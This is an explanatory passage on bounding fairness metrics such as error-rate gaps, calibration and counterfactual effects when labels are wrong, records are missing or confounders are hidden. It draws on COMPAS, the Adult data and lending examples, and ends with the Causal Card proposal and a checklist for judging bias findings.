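If the first lender's model treats a nameless file like one with a White-sounding name, removing names would raise the approval rate for Black applicants from 60% to 70%. The auditor would have to check that assumption, because a missing name can itself affect the decision. One of the eight models that Abdullah X tested gave applications lower scores when they included a surname, whether elite, common or rare.

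## Bounding the answer and reporting what it rests on

An auditor who doesn't know how many labels are wrong can still bound a metric by calculating the smallest and largest values consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. Statisticians call this partial identification. A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation for larger and larger violations of an assumption, to find how large a violation would have to be to change the conclusion.

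### The calculation step by step

In the promotion records that three different processes could have produced, group b has 1,000 workers. Managers rated 300 of them as good, and the model recommended exactly those 300. The true positive rate is 100% in both groups, so the measured gap is zero. An auditor who suspects that managers underrated some of group b could proceed as follows:

1. Draw the causal graph. Arrows lead from the quality of the work and from group membership to the rating, so the rating can differ from the true outcome in group b.
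2. Choose a parameter for the size of the violation. Here it is the number of good workers in group b with a poor rating. Suppose independent assessors re-rate a random 100 of the 700 poor ratings and find two mistakes. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate reaches 7%, which would be about 50 of the 700.
3. Find the smallest and largest values of the metric. With no mistakes, the true positive rate is 100%. With 50, the model recommended 300 of 350 good workers, or 86%. If group a's ratings are right, the gap lies between 0 and 14 points.
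4. Find the break-even point. If the company tolerates a gap of 5 points, 16 wrong ratings would be enough to exceed it.

Several problems can occur at once. If the records also omit 50 good workers whom the model would not recommend, the true positive rate could be as low as 300 out of 400, and the gap could be as large as 25 points.

The model in this example made no errors on the recorded labels, so every misrated worker must be someone it passed over. Usually the wrong labels could be on either side of the decision. In the first lending example, the model approved 30 people in group b, of whom 24 repaid, and refused 70, of whom 16 would have repaid. Suppose that up to 10 people listed as defaulters actually repaid:

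| Group b | As recorded | Possible range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| False positive rate | 10% | 0% to 12% | 12 points |
| True positive rate | 60% | 48% to 65% | 17 points |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% to 100% | 20 points |

Group b's true positive rate is lowest if the model refused all 10 of these people, and highest if the only wrong labels are those of the six approved applicants listed as defaulters. Group a's rate is 80%, so the gap is between 15 and 32 points. More errors of this kind could not close the gap, because only six approved applicants are listed as defaulters. Errors in the other direction could close it, since group b's rate would also be 80% if 10 of the 16 refused applicants listed as repayers would really have defaulted.

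### How much hidden reoffending would change the COMPAS findings

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, applied this reasoning to COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica examined. The data record new arrests, but courts want to know about new offences. To keep the analysis simple, they assumed that everyone with a new arrest had reoffended and that the records of Black defendants were accurate. Under these assumptions, the only people mislabelled were white defendants who had reoffended without being arrested.

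Let TP, FN, FP and TN be the shares of white defendants who are true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives in the records, and let h be the share who are hidden reoffenders. Then:

FN/(TP + FN + h) ≤ false negative rate ≤ (FN + h)/(TP + FN + h)

(FP − h)/(FP + TN − h) ≤ false positive rate ≤ FP/(FP + TN − h)

TP/(TP + FP) ≤ positive predictive value ≤ (TP + h)/(TP + FP)

Some people had dismissed the gap in error rates as a by-product of different reoffending rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. If 12% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the two rates would be equal. Applying the formulas to ProPublica's figures gives:

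| | White, as recorded | White, with 12% hidden | Black, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 4% to 29% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 37% to 60% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 59% to 94% | 63% |

Neither gap in error rates disappears, even with equal reoffending rates. The two gaps also can't both shrink, because the white false positive rate rises only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders as high-risk, and the white false negative rate falls only if it rated more than 52% that way. Fogliato and colleagues found that for most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders, the gaps were larger than in the records.

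Other conclusions about COMPAS are less secure. The score appeared well calibrated, with similar rates of rearrest for Black and white defendants at each score. But a statistical test would reject calibration if there were just 20 hidden reoffenders, all with a score of 8. If no more than about a tenth of the white reoffenders at any score could be hidden, it would take 30. These are worst cases, and a test can reject calibration even when the difference is small. The result therefore weakens the evidence for calibration but doesn't show that the score is badly calibrated.

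The range for AUC is also wide. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, and guessing gives 0.5. In the records, AUC was about 0.69 for both groups. If 12% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, their AUC could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84.

Small errors can also undermine a finding of bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a similar score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it clearly overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. If 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, the score could be well calibrated for actual reoffending.

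### Fourteen datasets and three kinds of error

Deriving such formulas by hand is slow, and each new assumption requires new ones. Fawkes and colleagues, who found measurement problems in every benchmark dataset they examined, automated the calculation. If group, label and prediction each take only a few values, people can respond to the variables in a causal graph in only a limited number of ways. Any causal model with that graph can then be described by the share of people who respond in each way. A program searches for the shares that make the metric as large or as small as possible while reproducing the records and staying within the chosen limit on errors. If it stops early, the bounds are wider than necessary but still valid. The software, Autobounds, comes from a group that includes Knox and Mummolo, two of the researchers in the policing dispute.

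They studied three problems:

| Problem | Parameter | Share of datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The label only stands in for the true outcome | Share of labels that are wrong | 69% |
| Selection bias | Share of the population missing | 85% |
| The organisation's other policies affect the outcome | Average effect of the policy | 85% |

The bank that sets both loan approvals and interest rates is an example of the last problem. At least two problems were present in 92% of the datasets. These percentages are approximate because they correspond to counts out of 13, while the text gives the number of datasets as 14 and the appendix classifies only 12. In the appendix, eight of the 12 have all three problems. The classifications are also judgements about how someone might use the data rather than measurements of how many records are wrong.

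To check their method, Fawkes and colleagues reproduced the COMPAS bounds, and their results matched the earlier formulas at every point they tested. They then varied the assumptions. In one variation, they assumed that the recorded label depended only on group and true outcome, so the hidden reoffenders were a random sample of white reoffenders. The white false negative rate then stays at 48% no matter how many are hidden. With exactly 12% hidden, the false positive rate is 16% and the predictive value is 77%, instead of the wide ranges in the table above.

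Removing one arrow from the graph therefore eliminated the uncertainty about all three rates. As with the misrated part-time workers, the answer depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern the model can predict. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions like this create a false sense of security. They recommend running the analysis with as few assumptions as possible, then adding others one at a time to see which ones produce the result.

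Small amounts of label error and missing data can together make a fairness metric almost uninformative. Fawkes and colleagues trained a model on the Adult income data to satisfy equalized odds. When they allowed for up to 5% of labels being wrong and up to 5% of the population being missing, the upper bound on the violation reached the metric's maximum. If the protected attribute is sex, this is partly because women with a positive label make up only about 3.6% of the records, so errors in 5% of all labels could affect every one of them. An auditor who can justify a separate error limit for each group will usually get narrower bounds.

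They trained 18 models on each of the 14 datasets, using three model types and six fairness criteria. On average, demographic parity was the most robust metric. Gaps in false positive and false negative rates came next, followed by equalized odds, which takes the larger of those two gaps. Predictive parity was the most fragile. The order is similar in the lending example, where the width is zero for the approval rate and 20 points for the predictive value.

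The ranking varied between datasets. On Adult and COMPAS, the positive predictive value was the most fragile metric. On the German credit, law school and student data, the false negative rate was among the most fragile, along with the predictive value for people whom the model rejects. Robustness alone isn't enough reason to choose a metric. Demographic parity is robust to label errors only because it doesn't use the labels, so it can't show whether a model rejects good workers.

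For selective labels, Valdrighi and colleagues start from the largest gap an organisation is willing to accept and derive conditions sufficient to keep the true gap below it. Their method also covers more than two groups, by comparing the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

### Bounds when a confounder is missing

The same approach works for causal quantities. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) derived bounds on direct effects, indirect effects and differences due to common causes. Its parameter, Γ (gamma), measures the strength of the hidden confounding. In the simplest case, Γ is the largest factor by which a hidden trait could multiply or divide the odds that a person belongs to a given group, so a value of 1 means no hidden confounding.

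The earlier lender approved 62.5% of married and 47.5% of unmarried applicants, although marriage had no effect on its decisions. An auditor without the applicants' ages would get these bounds on the effect of marriage:

| Γ | Possible effect of marriage on approval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 points |
| 1.4 | 0 to 27 points |
| 3 | −23 to 43 points |

A hidden trait with a Γ of 1.4 could account for the whole gap. Age has a Γ of 3, because half of all applicants are married, but married people outnumber unmarried people three to one among older applicants and are outnumbered three to one among younger ones. An auditor who assumed that no hidden trait could have a Γ above 1.2 would wrongly conclude that marriage affects approval. To choose a plausible value for Γ, the auditor could check how strongly recorded traits such as income are related to marital status, or ask people who know the applicants.

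Schröder and colleagues found in simulations that the bounds contained the true effects as long as Γ was large enough, while estimates that ignored hidden confounding were wrong. They also trained models to keep the worst-case effects small. On data from a US survey of prisoners convicted of drug offences, an ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white people than for white people, while their model predicted similar lengths for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in those data, so the comparison doesn't show that their model was fair.

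Checking counterfactual fairness gives a range even without a hidden confounder. At the engineering employer, for example, between 34 and 74 of the 100 women would have got a different decision if they had been men. In 2019, Kilbertus and others studied how hidden confounding affects this criterion. According to Schröder and colleagues, the 2019 method allowed hidden common causes only among a person's recorded characteristics and assumed a particular form for the equations.

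Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, do not assume a form for the equations. They use an algorithm to find causal graphs compatible with the data and discard those that contradict existing knowledge, such as a graph in which a criminal record influences age. For each remaining graph, they draw thousands of complete causal models that could have produced the data. They calculate the fairness measure in each model and report the range containing the middle 95% of the values. This range depends partly on how they draw the models, so it can be narrower than worst-case bounds. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the range contained the true value for all three effects they tested.

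In the COMPAS data, Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to have a score above 5. The method attributed 23 to 28 points to common causes of race and the score. It bounded the indirect effect of sex between −6 and 17 points, a range that includes zero and so leaves the direction of the effect undetermined.

The range for race is narrow mostly because the graph contained no path of arrows from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects were therefore zero by construction, and the whole raw gap had to be attributed to common causes. A graph with an arrow from race to prior offences, which could represent heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, might give a different result. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that another discovery algorithm could produce different graphs.

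### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

Lenders and employers often have no data on race because the law restricts collecting it. Some auditors guess each person's race from other information, such as their neighbourhood. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can be fair with respect to the guessed attribute but not the actual one.

Suppose four neighbourhoods have 100 applicants each, of whom 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% belong to group a and the rest to group b. An auditor assigns everyone in the first two neighbourhoods to group a and everyone else to group b. If the lender approves only the applicants from the first and third neighbourhoods, the approval rate is 50% for both guessed groups. But the true approval rates are 65% for group a (130 of 200 people) and 35% for group b (70 of 200).

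According to *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025), Kallus, Mao and Zhou showed that auditors usually can't determine the exact size of a fairness violation from such proxies. Auditors can calculate bounds on its size if another dataset contains the missing attribute. In an example from *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), a bank knows its applicants' savings and occupations, and a census contains people's occupations and ethnicities, so occupation connects the two datasets.

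In a simplified version, the connecting variable is neighbourhood. A lender receives 500 applications from the north of a city and approves 80% of them, and receives 500 from the south and approves 40%. The census gives group b's share of each area. In a mixed city it is 20% in the north and 60% in the south, and in a segregated city it is 5% and 95%. If applicants resemble residents, the approval rates are:

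| | Mixed city | Segregated city |
|---|---|---|
| Group a approved | 50% to 100% | 75% to 85% |
| Group b approved | 0% to 75% | 35% to 45% |
| Gap in group a's favour | −25 to 100 points | 30 to 50 points |
| Gap if approval is unrelated to group within each area | 17 points | 36 points |

Group b's approval rate in the segregated city is lowest if as many of the refusals as possible went to group b. All 25 of its northern applicants could be among the 100 refused there. In the south, the lender refused only 300 people, so it must have approved at least 175 of the 475 applicants from group b. The lowest possible rate is therefore 175 out of 500, or 35%.

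Ramineni and colleagues tested this approach in 25,000 simulated audits with three yes-or-no variables. The bounds always contained the true gap in approval rates but were 57 percentage points wide on average. The average of all the gaps consistent with the data was close to the true gap across the simulations as a whole, but individual estimates were often off by around 15 points. When they applied the approach to the Adult income data, every possible ratio of women's rate to men's was below 0.8, so the model failed the 80 percent rule even though the auditor couldn't determine the exact ratio.

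### Are wide bounds useless?

An auditor who reports a gap of between −25 and 100 points tells the lender very little. A single estimate of 17 points is more precise, but it requires assuming that approval is unrelated to group within each area. That rules out any discrimination between neighbours from different groups, which may be what the auditor is looking for. The auditor cannot test the assumption with the lender's files and the census.

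Wide bounds can still settle a question when the whole range is on one side of a threshold. The Adult ratio was below 0.8 throughout its range, and the lending gap in true positive rates was at least 15 points. No distribution of the 12% of hidden reoffenders made the COMPAS error rates equal.

When the range includes both bias and no bias, the break-even point is often more informative than the range. The company with the promotion model could learn that 16 wrong ratings out of 700 would push the gap above 5 points. If re-rating suggests an error rate of 2% or more, the company shouldn't claim that the gap is below 5 points. The calculation also shows where more data would help most. In the mixed city, asking a sample of applicants for their ethnicity would narrow the range far more than collecting another year of applications.

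The objection is stronger when the bounds depend on an absurd worst case, such as errors that all affect women with high incomes. Auditors should then add limits they can defend, and report the results with and without them. If the range is still uninformative, auditors cannot answer the question from the records.

An organisation could also use wide bounds to dismiss every accusation. Whether it should have to prove that a model is fair, or a critic should have to prove that it is biased, is a matter of policy rather than statistics. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) separates the two purposes of an audit when the uncertainty comes from sampling. The auditor first fixes the largest acceptable gap. One procedure limits the risk of falsely declaring a violation. Two others are more sensitive but raise more false alarms, so they suit a search for cases to investigate. An auditor could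 treat bounds the same way, declaring a violation only if the whole range exceeds the limit and investigating further if only part of it does.

### Causal Cards

Assumptions often disappear between the analysis and the decision. An analyst may write that race has no identified path to an outcome in a particular graph, and a manager may later read that race has no effect. In October 2026, Zanna and colleagues proposed a document called a Causal Card to accompany each claim about fairness. It has six parts:

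1. The decision, the people it concerns and the exact claim
2. The causal graph or graphs, and where they came from
3. The assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion
4. Whether the finding holds in other plausible graphs
5. The status of the claim, which can be stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved
6. What the organisation decided to do

The status applies to one claim rather than a whole graph, because the same graph may support one conclusion well and another badly. Keeping the decision separate from the finding lets the organisation act before the evidence is conclusive. Zanna and colleagues say that uncertainty may justify more precaution where serious harm is possible.

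They illustrated the card with three causal discovery algorithms, which infer arrows from patterns of association in the data. They applied all three to the same variables in the Adult data and looked for paths of arrows leading to income:

- PC, or Peter-Clark, found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths, for example through marital status and working hours.
- Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) also found a direct path from sex, but no path from race.
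- Fast Causal Inference (FCI) could establish the direction of every arrow on a path only for marital status. It left the paths from race, sex and age unresolved.

An analyst who used only GES might have reported that race doesn't affect income. The completed card instead classifies the claims as assumption-sensitive or unresolved, because no complete path from a protected attribute appeared in all three graphs. It also lists influences missing from the data, such as discrimination and inherited wealth.

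Some disagreement was predictable because FCI allows for hidden common causes and PC does not. Zanna and colleagues don't claim that the three graphs are equally plausible, and a real audit would also use knowledge from outside the data. The example shows that the choice of algorithm can determine the answer, but it doesn't test the card. Nobody has yet studied whether managers or auditors understand these cards or make better decisions with them. Zanna and colleagues give no general rule for choosing alternative graphs, so an organisation could include only those that support its position.

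### Questions for judging a finding of bias

A reader who is given a bias finding, or a finding of no bias, can ask:

1. Which quantity did the auditor measure, and for which people?
2. Who is missing from the records, and does that depend on group or outcome?
3. Who decided what the outcome was, and has anyone checked a sample of the labels independently?
4. Which variables did the auditor hold constant, and could the protected attribute have influenced them?
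5. Did people report their own group, or did the auditor infer it?
6. How large would each kind of error have to be to reverse the finding, and what evidence is there about its actual size?
7. Does the finding hold in other causal graphs that experts consider plausible?
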